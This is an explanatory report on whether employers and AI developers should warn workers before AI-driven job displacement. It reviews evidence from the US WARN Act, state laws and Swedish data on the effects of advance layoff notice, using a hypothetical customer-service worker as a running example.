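# Should AI Developers and Deployers Give Advance Warning of Job Displacement?

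## What would it mean to warn workers before AI displaces them?

Advance warning of job displacement is information that reaches workers before their jobs end, early enough for them to respond. Governments already require some warning. In the United States, the WARN Act of 1988 makes larger employers give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. The spread of artificial intelligence (AI) has raised the question of whether workers should hear sooner, and whether the companies that build AI, as well as the employers that use it, owe them a warning. Giella reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) that employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts between January and November 2026, about a fifth of the cuts counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

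Displacement means losing a job because the employer abolishes the position or closes the workplace, not because of anything the worker did. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), the official American count, similarly covers people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, because there was too little work, or because their position or shift was abolished. By that definition, 7.4 million people were displaced from 2023 to 2025, up from 6.3 million in the previous survey period. None of the categories identifies technology as the cause. A job lost to AI would probably be counted as an abolished position, a category that accounted for 44.4 percent of losses among workers with at least three years in the job.

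A developer is a company that builds AI models and sells or releases them. A deployer is an employer that uses AI in its own operations. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) uses both terms only for software that influences decisions such as hiring and firing, but here they also cover AI that does the work itself. A company that builds a model and uses it to run its own help desk is both. The distinction matters because a deployer knows its staff and its plans, while a developer knows what its models can do and has some idea of what the next ones will do. The developer usually has no dealings with the people whose jobs are at risk.

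### Three kinds of warning

| Warning | Who gives it | Who receives it | How far ahead | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layoff notice | The deployer | The affected workers, often a government office too | Weeks or months | A layoff that the employer has already decided on |
| Workforce forecast | The deployer | Its staff, its investors or the public | One to three years | Jobs that the employer expects to cut or stop filling |
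| Occupational forecast | Government statisticians, researchers or developers | Anyone | Several years | Employment in a whole occupation or economy |

A hypothetical insurance company in Ohio has 200 customer-service representatives. One of them, Dana, is 44 and has worked there for nine years. She earns $39,680 a year, the median for the occupation in May 2023 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. The job typically requires a high-school diploma and brief on-the-job training. Early in 2027, the insurer buys an AI agent that can answer routine calls.

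Dana could have consulted an occupational forecast before the insurer bought anything. The Bureau projected that her occupation would lose 162,700 of its 2,982,900 jobs, or 5 percent, between 2022 and 2032. Its August 2026 edition starts from 2,666,000 jobs in 2025 and projects 141,800 fewer by 2035. (If the two starting counts are comparable, the occupation lost about 317,000 jobs in three years, nearly twice the loss the Bureau had projected for ten.) These forecasts are of little use to Dana, because a decline of about 5 percent over a decade is a poor reason to leave a job she has held for nine years, and she can't learn anything from them about her own employer. They are more useful to an 18-year-old choosing between a call centre and a training course, who would give up little by avoiding the occupation.

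In March 2027 the insurer's managers forecast that the 200 positions will shrink to about 100 by the end of 2028. Real employers have similar expectations. Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths* (2025) describes a survey in which more than 80 percent of organisations expected to have fewer service agents within 18 months. But they were telling Gartner, a research and advisory firm, which is not the same as telling their own agents.

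Suppose the insurer does tell them. Dana now has about 20 months to prepare. She can take an evening course in claims handling, apply for a transfer inside the company, plan a move, or put off buying a house in a town with few other employers. If she saves a tenth of her gross pay over that time, she will have about $6,600, or two months' wages. If the representatives have a union, it can bargain over retraining and severance pay before the company's plans are final.

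The forecast could also hurt Dana. If the AI agent handles fewer calls than the managers hoped and the company keeps 170 people, she may have paid for a course she didn't need, or left a good job for a worse one. A warning that isn't followed by job losses is a false alarm, and it mainly hurts the people who believed it.

By September 2028, 40 representatives have quit or retired, and the insurer has replaced none of them. It then gives 60 of the remaining 160, including Dana, 60 days' notice that they will be laid off. She now knows for certain that she will lose her job, and when. She can look for work while she still has a wage and try to negotiate her severance. But most retraining takes longer than 60 days, and so does selling a house. A tenth of her pay over that period is about $650.

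### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

The insurer has eliminated 100 jobs and given notice of 60. It cut the other 40 through attrition, leaving posts empty as people quit or retired. It owed nobody notice for those 40 because it laid nobody off from them, and the Bureau's survey would not count someone who quit or retired as displaced. The people who lose out are those who would have applied for the vacancies, and they have no way of knowing that they are affected.

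Customer service departments seem to reduce staff more often through attrition than through layoffs. Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 service leaders in September and October 2025 and found that 63 percent were reducing frontline staff gradually through attrition, while 31 percent had made or were planning AI-driven layoffs through the first quarter of 2027. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a later Gartner survey of 275 leaders: 45 percent had a hiring freeze, 39 percent were moving agents to other business units, and 20 percent were using forced reductions. Hiring freezes can be lifted, so the 45 percent figure does not measure permanent job losses.

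Ordinary turnover makes it easy for employers to cut jobs without layoffs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 289,500 openings a year for customer-service representatives, all to replace workers who leave. It also projects that the number of these jobs will fall by an average of about 14,200 a year. Employers as a group could make that entire reduction by leaving about one in twenty vacancies unfilled.

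Individual companies often want to cut staff faster than that. Uber cut 10 percent of its customer-service team in favour of AI in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team*). The trade publication Customer Experience Dive reported layoffs at two software companies. Atlassian laid off 350 people in customer service and support, and Salesforce went from about 9,000 support staff to about 5,000. Salesforce's chief executive credited AI agents with handling millions of conversations.

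A hiring cessation occurs when an employer permanently stops hiring for a position. California's SB 951, which the governor signed in September 2026, defines a "technological cessation in hiring" as a permanent end to hiring or contracting for an occupation or position, caused at least partly by the employer's use of AI or other automation (GovBuddy, *SB 951*, 2026). The definition applies even if everyone already in the position stays. Earlier versions of the bill would have required employers to notify the state of such a cessation (CalMatters, *SB 951*, 2026). Legislators removed that requirement before passage and instead ordered a study, due by January 2028. Of the three kinds of warning, then, only a workforce forecast could have covered all 100 of the insurer's lost jobs.

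### What losing a job costs

The standard estimate comes from *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), which found that long-serving workers who left distressed firms suffered long-term losses averaging 25 percent of their annual earnings. On Dana's salary, that would be $9,920 a year.

In the working paper of the same title, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) followed the quarterly earnings of a 5 percent sample of Pennsylvania's workers from 1974 to 1986, keeping only people who had spent at least six years with one firm. They defined the loss as the difference between what a displaced worker earned and what the same worker could have expected to earn without being displaced then or later. They estimated those expected earnings from people who stayed in their jobs, adjusting for age, sex and each person's usual level of earnings. The estimated loss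 was larger when they also allowed each person a separate rate of earnings growth, in case firms were selectively displacing workers whose pay was already lagging.

Their main results concern mass layoffs, where a firm's employment had fallen more than 30 percent below its late-1970s peak. Six years after leaving such a firm, workers still earned $1,500 a quarter less than expected, in 1987 dollars, with little recovery after the third year. Their earnings had started to slip about three years before the separation, and were about $1,000 below the expected level in the last quarter before it. Temporary layoffs had also become more frequent by then. A notice 60 days before the separation would have reached workers like these after much of the damage to their earnings had begun.

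It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI. Pennsylvania went through a severe recession in the early 1980s, and Jacobson and colleagues estimate that long-term losses would have been about 30 percent smaller in a labour market as strong as Philadelphia's. A company that replaces some of its support staff with AI may be in good financial health, so workers who left firms with no mass layoff might be a closer comparison. Their earnings recovered within three to five years, but this group probably includes more people who left by choice. The sample also excluded anyone who went a full calendar year without wages, which biases the estimated losses downward by leaving out some of the worst cases.

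More recent work gives a smaller but still large figure. Equitable Growth (2021), a brief from an American research organisation, describes a study in which workers who lost long-held jobs earned just under half their previous pay in the first few months and were still 15 percent down after five years. For Dana, a 15 percent drop would be about $5,950 a year. The newest official figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, cover a shorter span. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of long-tenured workers displaced over the previous three years had jobs again. Among those who had gone from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent two years earlier.

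A warning could reduce only part of this cost. The economists whose work Equitable Growth describes attribute most of the lasting loss to the break-up of a good match between worker and employer, which notice can't preserve. Notice might give someone time to find a better next job, and the Pennsylvania data give a rough idea of how much that job matters. Displaced manufacturing workers who found another manufacturing job earned 18 to 20 percent less than expected, while those who left manufacturing earned 38 percent less. Some of that gap surely reflects differences between the people who stayed in manufacturing and those who left. The benefit of notice also depends on there being similar jobs to go to. If insurers, banks and retailers all automate their call centres in the same two years, an early start won't help Dana find another call-centre job.

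### What the case for warning has to establish

The case for warning workers holds only if warnings are useful, displacement can be forecast, and the warnings are truthful. A warning is useful if workers do better with it than they would have without it. The evidence on layoff notice is mixed. Malik and Rabier (2025), in *A Word of WARN-ing*, estimate that written notice of 30 days or more cuts short-term joblessness by 4 to 7 percentage points, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics found no statistically significant difference in re-employment between displaced workers with and without written notice.

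Forecastability means that someone can know about the losses early and reliably enough to announce them. The customer-service surveys give some reason to doubt this. In 2025, more than 80 percent of organisations expected to have fewer agents within 18 months, but in the survey that Gibson reported in November 2026, 21 percent had reduced headcount because of AI. The gap is wide, though it is not a clean measure of error because the surveys had different questions and respondents.

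Employers and developers may also have reasons not to be truthful about displacement. An employer that announces cuts two years ahead may lose people it still needs, so it has a reason to keep quiet. An employer that wants to impress investors has a reason to credit AI with cuts it would have made anyway. A developer's prediction that its products will replace workers can also serve as advertising.

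These difficulties affect forecasts most. An employer giving layoff notice has already made the decision and set the date, so little is left to predict. The main doubt about such notice is whether 60 days is long enough to change what happens to someone like Dana.

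## Did advance notice help displaced workers in North America?

Most displaced workers in the United States don't get the 60 days' notice set out in the WARN Act, either because the act doesn't cover their layoff or because their employer doesn't comply. Workers who do get notice seem somewhat more likely to go straight into another job. Researchers have found much less evidence that notice shortens long spells of unemployment.

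### What the WARN Act requires

The act applies to private employers with at least 100 employees, not counting part-timers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*, a 2013 guide to the law. Such an employer must give 60 days' written notice in any of these cases, each judged at a single site:

- a plant closing that costs at least 50 people their jobs
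- a layoff of at least 50 people who make up at least a third of the site's workforce
- a layoff of 500 or more people, whatever their share of the workforce

The notice goes to the workers or their union, to the state office that helps displaced workers, and to the head of the local government. The employer must state what it plans to do, whether the change is permanent, when it starts and whom to ask about it. Federal law doesn't require the employer to give a reason, though some states now ask whether AI is one.

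The insurer's layoff of 60 of its 160 remaining representatives affects 37.5 percent of them, so it meets the one-third rule if the call centre is a separate site. If the representatives shared the site with 100 underwriters, the same 60 people would be 23 percent of the workforce, and the insurer would owe Dana no notice. Small layoffs within 90 days count together unless the employer can show that they had separate causes, so an insurer that cut 30 people in September and 30 the following January could also avoid the rule.

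Employers may give shorter notice in three situations. The first is when a failing company is looking for money or customers to keep a plant open and believes in good faith that notice would keep it from getting them. The second is when something happens that the employer couldn't reasonably foresee, such as a major client cancelling a contract, and the third is a natural disaster. A planned switch to AI agents would be hard to fit under any of these exceptions.

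No government agency enforces the WARN Act. The Department of Labor writes the regulations but cannot investigate or punish violations. Workers, unions or local governments have to sue in federal court, which can't stop the layoff but can award each worker back pay and benefits for the missing days of notice, up to 60 days. An employer may also owe a civil fine of $500 a day, but it can avoid the fine by paying the workers in full within three weeks. An employer that skips notice and loses in court therefore pays roughly what it would have paid in wages. The act doesn't penalize employers for announcing layoffs that never happen, although the regulations forbid them to issue notices continually just to avoid liability.

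### Did employers give more notice?

Few workers had 60 days' notice before the WARN Act. The government counts displaced workers every two years in the Displaced Worker Survey, a supplement to its main household survey. *Why WARN?* (Ehrenberg and Jakubson, 1990) tabulated the January 1988 survey for people who had lost full-time jobs after at least three years with the firm. About 58 percent had received notice or expected the layoff, but only 20 percent had written notice, and 7 percent had written notice of two months or more.

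The act seemed to change little at first. Between February and December 1989, employers in New York sent notices covering 22,822 workers, while 490,889 people in the state began to draw unemployment insurance. Even if half of them were waiting for their old employers to recall them, fewer than one displaced worker in ten had notice under the act. Ehrenberg and Jakubson blamed the act's exemptions. They thought compliance was high, partly because federal lawyers knew of only eight to ten lawsuits. Addison and Blackburn (1994), in *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act*, compared workers who lost jobs in 1983–88 with those who lost them in 1989–91. They found at most a small increase in notice of the required length, and they too at least partly blamed the size thresholds.

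Those studies ended too early to capture a later rise in advance notice. *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act* (Fallick, Jacobs and Krolikowski, Cleveland Fed, 2024) uses the same survey through 2022, covering about 45,000 displaced workers. The share who received written notice at least 30 days before their job ended rose from about 9 percent in 1990–91 to about 20 percent in 1992–93, and it has stayed near the higher level. The economists suspect that notice was rare at first because many employers did not know the rules or did not expect anyone to enforce them. A third of the employers surveyed by Congress's auditors said they were unaware of the act's provisions or unclear about them, and lawsuits only began to climb in 1991.

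The rise appeared in every region of the country, which is consistent with a federal law but also with any other nationwide change in those two years. No states were exempt from the act, so none can serve as a comparison group. The act is still the most likely cause. Even after the rise, about four in five displaced workers lost their jobs without lengthy notice.

Some of those workers probably had a right to notice. In 2003 the same auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, tried to match 5,349 WARN notices to layoffs in federal statistics. According to the Congressional Research Service, they could match only 717, and they found 1,257 layoffs and closings that appeared to require notice but had none on file. If each matched notice stands for one event, employers gave notice in only about 36 percent of these cases. The scarcity of lawsuits in 1990 was therefore weak evidence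 of compliance. Employers sometimes give notice voluntarily, as they did with about 30 percent of the first 167 notices in Pennsylvania, so the unmatched notices were not necessarily false alarms.

### Do workers with notice find jobs sooner?

The first large studies of individual workers used the surveys of January 1984 and 1986, in which interviewers asked only whether the worker had received advance notice or expected the layoff. A worker who had merely noticed that the warehouse was empty could answer yes, just like one who had received a letter from the company. These studies therefore estimate the benefit of knowing about a layoff in advance, whether or not the employer gave notice.

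*The Effect of Advance Notification of Plant Closings on Unemployment* (Addison and Portugal, 1987) studied people who lost jobs in plant shutdowns between 1979 and 1984. Those who knew in advance spent less time out of work, about 35 percent less according to the review in *Advance Notice Provisions in Plant Closing Legislation* (Ehrenberg and Jakubson, 1988). The gains went mostly to people who never drew unemployment insurance, especially those who left before the plant shut. People out of work long enough to draw insurance gained much less.

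Ehrenberg and Jakubson's own analysis of the 1984 survey helps explain that pattern. They separated the chance of having any gap between jobs from the length of the gap. About 10 percent of the men and more than 15 percent of the women had no gap at all. Notice made this significantly more likely, especially for men who lost their jobs in shutdowns, and particularly the white-collar workers among them. But for workers who had a gap, notice did not change how long it lasted. It also did not raise their later earnings, except among white-collar women who lost their jobs in layoffs.

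Swaim and Podgursky (1990), in *Advance Notice and Job Search*, argued that researchers had been modelling notice wrongly, because it helps people start looking for work earlier rather than search better after the job ends. They built a model in which people search with different intensity before and after losing the job, and fitted it to the combined 1984 and 1986 surveys. Advance knowledge significantly shortened joblessness for most groups, and in their simulations even fairly modest notice helped many workers substantially. Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues (2024), in *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency*, also made earlier search central to their Swedish study.

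From 1988, interviewers also asked whether the notice was in writing and how far ahead it was given, and the estimated benefits shrank. *Advance Notice and Postdisplacement Joblessness* (Ruhm, 1992) found that lengthy written notice slightly raised the chance of avoiding joblessness but did not shorten the average spell. Household heads, women, non-white workers and people in places with high unemployment did have significantly less joblessness when given such notice. After accounting for employers' choice of whom to notify, Ruhm estimated that notice reduced joblessness by two to five working days overall.

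Addison and Portugal (1992), in *Advance Notice and Unemployment*, got more uneven results from the same survey. Longer written notice may have more than doubled the share of white-collar workers who moved directly to a new job, but written notice of any length did nothing of the kind for blue-collar workers. Informal warning helped men in both groups. (If one worker in ten would have moved directly anyway, doubling that share still leaves eight in ten with a gap.)

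Ehrenberg and Jakubson point out that a letter matters only if the worker learns something from it, so a rumour could help as much as a letter. Burgess and Low (1992), in *Preunemployment Job Search and Advance Job Loss Notice*, found that over a third of workers without notice looked for a new job before losing the old one, while over 40 percent of workers with notice did not. Comparing people with and without letters therefore understates the value of searching early. Letters might matter more in layoffs due to AI than they did in the shutdowns of the 1980s, because workers at a struggling steel mill could often see the closure coming, while a profitable employer replacing workers with AI may give no sign until the notice arrives.

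### Why notified workers seemed slower to find work

Several studies found that workers with generous notice were more likely to avoid unemployment, but that those who did become unemployed found work much more slowly than unemployed workers who had received no notice. Addison and Blackburn (1997), in *A Puzzling Aspect of the Effect of Advance Notice on Unemployment*, used the 1988 and 1990 surveys to test three possible explanations: unemployment benefits might have led notified workers to delay returning to work, employers might have notified people with worse prospects, or earlier researchers might have erred by ignoring the time that notified workers spent searching before their jobs ended.

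The data supported the explanation about search time, which a made-up example can illustrate. Suppose 100 workers start looking for jobs on the same day. Fifty are easy to place and fifty are hard to place. Each month, half of the easily placed workers still looking find work, compared with a tenth of the others. Without notice, 30 workers find jobs in their first month of unemployment. With two months' notice, if they search just as hard during it, 47 find work before their jobs end. Of the 53 who become unemployed, only about 10, or 19 percent, find work in the following month. They appear slower to find jobs because most of the easily placed workers found work during the notice period.

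Addison and Blackburn allowed for workers searching less intensely before displacement than after it. With that adjustment, otherwise similar workers left unemployment in the same pattern whether or not they had notice. So notice probably doesn't make people complacent, but it doesn't improve their search either. In this account, it helps by giving them extra time to search.

### Does notice lead to better-paid work?

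In another paper that used the 1988 survey, John Addison described a reversal in findings. Studies of the earlier surveys had mostly found less joblessness and no gain in pay, while studies of the newer ones found little reduction in joblessness and substantial gains in pay. In *Job changing after displacement*, he found that workers with more than two months' written notice seemed to make better job matches and earn more as a result, though they had no less unemployment. In *Advance Notice, Job Search, and Postdisplacement Earnings*, Ruhm (1994) found that workers who had received the notice the law now requires earned about 10 percent more than others three to five years after losing their jobs.

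Ten percent of Dana's salary is $3,968 a year, which would be worth much more than five working days. But Ruhm did not think it was clear that notice caused the difference. The result also reverses when the survey questions change, so it is a weak basis for expecting higher pay.

### Employers choose whom to notify

Nearly all of this evidence concerns notice that employers gave voluntarily or under union contracts. Employers chose whom to tell, so workers who got notice may already have differed from those who didn't. Economists call this selection, and it can bias comparisons of the two groups in either direction.

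Fallick (1994), in *The Endogeneity of Advance Notice and Fear of Destructive Attrition*, found that employers' fear of early departures significantly affected whether they gave notice of a plant closing. That fear may be exaggerated, since Ehrenberg and Jakubson found no sign that notified workers with longer service, more education or higher pay were more likely to quit early. But if it keeps employers quiet when their workers could easily find other jobs, notice goes mainly to workers with poor prospects and looks less useful than it is. Consistent with this, Ruhm found in 1994 that early warnings went disproportionately to people likely to earn low wages in their next job. An older study of 9,500 workers from 42 closed plants, which Ehrenberg and Jakubson review, found larger earnings losses among workers with notice, but this doesn't show that notice caused the losses.

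Other differences favour the workers with notice. In the data that Malik and Rabier used, displaced workers in states with their own WARN laws averaged 5.5 years with their employer and $886 a week in earnings. Those who had received written notice averaged 6.8 years and $1,027, and were more likely to have had health insurance through the job. Researchers can adjust for characteristics like these, but not for a manager's private opinion of which workers will cope.

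Canadian researchers found better ways to deal with the problem. *Mandatory Notice and Unemployment* (Jones and Kuhn, 1995) used records from Ontario's labour ministry. Workers with more notice had much less unemployment in the raw data. Most of that difference disappeared when the study adjusted for personal characteristics and used only the differences in notice between firms, which removes the effect of any favouritism within a firm. The remaining benefit came from short notice, which could substantially change a worker's chance of a brief spell of unemployment. Even very long notice had little effect on long-term unemployment.

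Friesen (1997), in *Mandatory Notice and the Jobless Durations of Displaced Workers*, looked at the notice workers were legally entitled to rather than the notice they received, since a legal entitlement doesn't depend on what an employer thinks of a particular worker. Using a Canadian survey of people displaced between 1981 and 1986, the study found that notice laws for large layoffs shortened joblessness after plant closures, while laws on notice to individuals had little effect. One possible reason, Friesen suggests, is that people whose workplace stays open hope to be rehired and put off looking for work. Dana's workplace stays open too, but she has little reason to expect the insurer to replace its AI agent with her. If this explanation is right, she may respond more like someone whose plant has closed.

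### What happened when states passed their own laws

Malik and Rabier applied a similar idea to the United States. Seven states adopted their own WARN laws between 2003 and 2019: California, Illinois, Iowa, New Hampshire, New Jersey, New York and Vermont. New York's law requires 90 days' notice. Iowa's requires only 30 days but covers employers with as few as 25 workers. California, Iowa and Vermont dropped the one-third rule. The sample contains 17,086 workers who lost private-sector jobs between 1993 and 2019, 2,079 of them under one of these laws. This group is much broader than the factory workers in many older studies and includes 377 customer-service representatives, investigators and adjusters.

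They first checked whether the laws increased notice. They compared the change in notice in each state that adopted a law with the change elsewhere over the same years, allowing for differences in pay, tenure, education, occupation and the state's economy. The laws raised the share of displaced workers who received lengthy notice by 4.1 percentage points. In states whose laws covered employers with fewer than 75 workers, the increase was 6.8 points.

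The Cleveland Fed economists charted how common lengthy notice was in three large states that had widened coverage, and found no discernible increase when the laws took effect. Their sample included so few workers from each state that the confidence intervals were wide, and they could easily have missed a rise of 4 points.

But Malik and Rabier's estimate may be too high. In states whose law kept the one-third rule, they excluded displaced workers unless their plant had closed, because the law might not have covered the others. If plant closings bring more notice than other layoffs even without a state law, this exclusion alone would raise the figure for the adopting states. A separate comparison without plant closings gives this concern some support. Lengthy notice rose by 2.9 points in states that had dropped the one-third rule and 0.7 points in states that had kept it, and neither figure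 was clearly different from zero.

There is better evidence that state laws can lengthen notice. After New York's law took effect in 2009, the median notice in the state's WARN filings rose from close to 60 days to close to 90 and stayed there. Illinois, which had not changed the required length, had no such increase. States seem to have been more successful at lengthening notice for workers who already received it than at extending notice to more workers.

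### Using the laws to measure the effect of notice

Malik and Rabier then used the state laws as an instrumental variable. An instrumental variable is something that changes who gets a treatment but has no other effect on the outcome. Here the treatment is lengthy notice. An employer can choose which workers to warn, but it doesn't choose when its state passes a law. If the laws affect workers only through notice, then

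effect of notice = (change in joblessness due to the laws) ÷ (change in notice due to the laws).

If a law leads to 4 more of every 100 displaced workers getting lengthy notice and 0.2 fewer being jobless, dividing 0.2 by 4 gives 0.05. Notice therefore reduced the chance of joblessness by 5 percentage points for the workers who got it because of the law. Economists usually estimate this effect in two stages, first predicting notice from the law and then predicting joblessness from the predicted notice.

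Malik and Rabier estimated the effect of lengthy notice in three ways. One, a plain comparison, adjusts for workers' characteristics but does not otherwise correct for selection.

| Outcome | Plain comparison | Two-stage estimate | Reweighted estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any jobless spell | −4.8 points | −72.4 points | −5.3 points |
| Jobless for more than a week | −4.9 points | −78.5 points | −6.0 points |
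| Employed when surveyed | +4.0 points | +39.8 points | +5.6 points |
| Moved from full-time to part-time work | −2.0 points | +86.4 points | −1.0 point |
| Weeks unemployed, if re-employed | −0.6 | +5.4 | +1.0 |
| Weekly earnings in current job | +8% | −82% | +8% |

The two-stage estimates can't be right. About 80 percent of the workers were jobless for more than a week, so a reduction of 78.5 points would mean that a month's notice almost eliminates joblessness of that length. If the laws gave lengthy notice to an additional 4.1 percent of workers and notice cut joblessness by 72.4 points, then the laws cut joblessness among all displaced workers by 3.0 points (3.2 points for spells of more than a week). Each law would have given notice to about 4 more workers in every 100 and spared 3 of them any time out of work.

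A realistic effect would be almost impossible to detect in these data. If notice cuts joblessness by 5 points, the laws would have reduced it by only 0.2 points overall. Chance or other changes in the adopting states could easily hide such a small difference, and dividing by 0.041 magnifies the error 24 times. This problem is usually called a weak instrument. By a common rule of thumb, an instrument should score at least 10 on a test of its strength, and the score for the state laws was at most 7.4.

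Malik and Rabier also regard the two-stage figures as implausibly large. They say the estimates for the other outcomes are imprecise but point towards faster or better re-employment. Only the estimate for the share employed when surveyed does so. Taken literally, the other three would mean that notice lengthened unemployment, pushed most full-time workers into part-time jobs and cut their pay by four-fifths. None of this is credible, which is a reason to distrust the favourable two-stage results as well.

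The preferred estimates come from reweighting the sample to represent workers who got lengthy notice only because of a state law. Nobody can identify these workers individually, so the method adjusts the weights using the characteristics of two groups whose notice didn't depend on a law: workers who got notice without one and workers who got none despite one. The reweighted sample then represents, on average, the workers whose notice did depend on the law. By these estimates, lengthy notice reduces the chance of any jobless spell by 5.3 percentage points and the chance of a spell longer than a week by 6.0 points. If the 60 representatives in Dana's layoff are typical, notice would spare three or four of them a gap between jobs.

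These figures are believable, but they add less to the plain comparison than they seem to. They differ from it by only about a point, which could mean that selection never mattered much or that the reweighting failed to remove it. The weights depend on the same laws that made such a weak instrument, and the analysis drops from 13,843 workers to 9,259. A benefit of about 5 points fits the older finding that notice helps some people avoid a gap, but it is not strong independent confirmation.

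### Who gains, and for how long

Lengthy notice reduced the chance of being jobless for more than a week by an estimated 9.2 percentage points for workers with no education beyond high school, and by 3.9 points for those with at least some college. Each estimate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Malik and Rabier urge caution about the larger figure. Their estimate for union members was higher still, at 11.4 points, but it comes from only 445 workers and is very imprecise.

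This looks like the opposite of Addison and Portugal's finding that written notice helped only white-collar workers. Malik and Rabier suggest that voluntary notice mostly benefited people who were already well placed, while legal requirements extended notice to workers who had rarely received it. The categories also overlap, since Dana has an office job and may have only a high-school diploma, which would put her in the favoured group in both studies.

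The longer-run results are weaker. In the reweighted estimates, workers with lengthy notice were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have a job when surveyed, up to three years after displacement. Their earnings were about 8 percent higher, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Weeks of unemployment and moves to part-time work did not clearly differ. The employment result also depends on the same doubtful weights.

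Ehrenberg and Jakubson point out that if the number of vacancies is fixed, workers with notice may take jobs that workers without it would have got. Surveys of individual workers can't detect this. Folbre, Leighton and Roderick came closer by studying how plant closings in Maine affected whole local labour markets. When a firm had voluntarily given at least a month's notice, local unemployment rose less in the month of the closing. But the local labour force also shrank, so some of the workers may have moved away or stopped looking rather than found jobs nearby. Ehrenberg and Jakubson add that required notice could be worthwhile even if it only changes who gets the jobs, because it would give low-paid, non-union workers the same head start that better-placed workers already had.

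## What does longer notice gain for workers and cost employers?

In Sweden, extra notice helped older office workers spend less time out of work and find better-paid jobs, but it also lowered their output in the jobs they were about to lose. Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search, and Efficiency* that the gains exceed the losses by about 0.3 of a month's pay per worker, though the uncertainty is large enough that the true balance could be negative. Their estimates of the gains are more reliable than most American estimates because many Swedish workers become entitled to longer notice when they turn 55, regardless of their employer's opinion of them.

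### Why employers keep layoffs to themselves

Cederlöf and colleagues start from a two-period model. An employer sets a worker's wage for both periods and then learns that her job won't be worth keeping in the second. She doesn't know this. If the employer tells her, she starts looking for another job and puts less effort into the current one, so the employer loses output. She benefits because she may avoid a gap between jobs or find a better job. Since the employer bears the whole cost of telling her and gets none of the benefit, it doesn't tell her unless a law requires it to, even when she would gain more than it would lose.

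Workers could in principle bargain for notice when they are hired. The model assumes that something stops them, and the economists suggest that people may overestimate how secure their jobs are.

A law requiring notice gives the worker a right to the information. The employer then has three options, and it chooses the cheapest:

- give notice, and lose some of the worker's output
- pay severance large enough to make up for the missing notice
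- delay the layoff, and keep paying a wage that the work no longer justifies

Suppose the law entitles Dana to two months' notice, which would be worth $4,000 to her. She would normally produce $7,000 of output in that time, and notice would reduce this by a third, or about $2,300. If the insurer instead kept her on for two extra months, it would pay her $6,600 for work that is now worth only $3,600, a loss of $3,000, so notice is its cheapest option. Dana gains $4,000 and the insurer loses $2,300, which leaves them $1,700 better off together than if it had said nothing.

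One of her colleagues plans to join his wife's business whenever the job ends, so two months' notice is worth only $1,000 to him. Giving him notice would still cost the insurer $2,300, so it pays him $1,000 instead, and he is as well off as he would have been with notice. The law has moved money from the insurer to him without wasting any output.

Delaying a layoff is the wasteful option. If Dana's work were still worth $5,100 over the two extra months, keeping her would cost the insurer only $1,500, so it would keep her rather than give notice. She would then spend two months on work worth less than her wage when she could have been moving to a job where she was more useful. In the model, the law reduces total output only through such delays, provided that employers are free to pay severance.

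### Comparing workers on either side of 55

Swedish law requires between one and six months' notice, depending on how long the worker has been with the employer. Many collective agreements for private-sector white-collar workers add another six months for people over 55 with at least ten years' service. Neither the law nor these agreements require severance, but unions often negotiate it.

The age limit allows the economists to use a regression discontinuity, a method that compares people just on either side of a cut-off. Someone notified at 54 years and 10 months should be much like someone notified at 55 years and 2 months, except that the older person may be entitled to more notice. Any sudden change in outcomes at 55 is therefore probably due to the entitlement. In simplified form, the equation is

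outcome = β × (1 if aged 55 or over, otherwise 0) + trend with age + other characteristics.

The trend can have a different slope on each side of 55, and β measures the jump at 55. The method fails if employers time layoffs to avoid the longer entitlement, but there was no sign of extra layoffs just before workers turned 55. Workers on either side of 55 also had similar earnings, education and length of service.

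The main sample contains 10,275 white-collar workers aged 52 to 58 whose employers gave them notice of a layoff between 2005 and 2016. It covers only layoffs of at least five people at one workplace, because employers don't have to report smaller ones, and it excludes bankruptcies.

| Outcome | Just under 55 | Change at 55 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice received | 6.7 months | +2.6 months |
| Time with the old employer, over two years | 7.9 months | +1.3 months |
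| Time without a job, over two years | 6.8 months | −1.2 months |
| Time with a new employer, over two years | 9.4 months | −0.1 months (not significant) |
| Pay in the new job compared with the old | −9.3% | +3.2 points |
| Earnings in the following calendar year | 361,000 kronor | +38,000 kronor |

Notice rose by 2.6 months rather than six, mainly because many of these workers had less than ten years' service, and partly because some employers paid severance in place of notice. Severance rose by about 17,000 kronor (roughly $1,650), or 53 percent of a month's wage, which fits the prediction that some employers would do this. Tax records don't list severance separately, so the economists estimated it by subtracting expected wages from what the old employer paid in the final year. Their estimates closely matched the severance that companies reported in a separate survey.

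Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues (2024), in *Online Appendix for "Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search and Efficiency"*, report that the estimated jump in notice at age 55 falls to between 1.3 and 1.6 months when the age trend is allowed to curve. They attribute the drop to errors in the recorded notification dates. People recorded as one month over 55 had almost the same range of notice periods as people recorded as one month under, which suggests that many were recorded on the wrong side of the cut-off. When the researchers excluded everyone within three months of the cut-off, the jump was 97 days, slightly more than three months. Their explanation is reasonable and makes the larger estimate more believable.

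### How much better off were the workers?

Workers just over 55 did not find new jobs any sooner after hearing about the layoff, but they spent more of the search in their old jobs and less of it out of work. They stayed only 1.3 months longer with 2.6 months' more notice, so about half of the extra notice went unused. About 57 percent of those under 55 who found a new job moved straight into it, and the longer entitlement raised that share by 7.5 percentage points. This is consistent with the American finding that notice mainly helps people avoid a gap between jobs.

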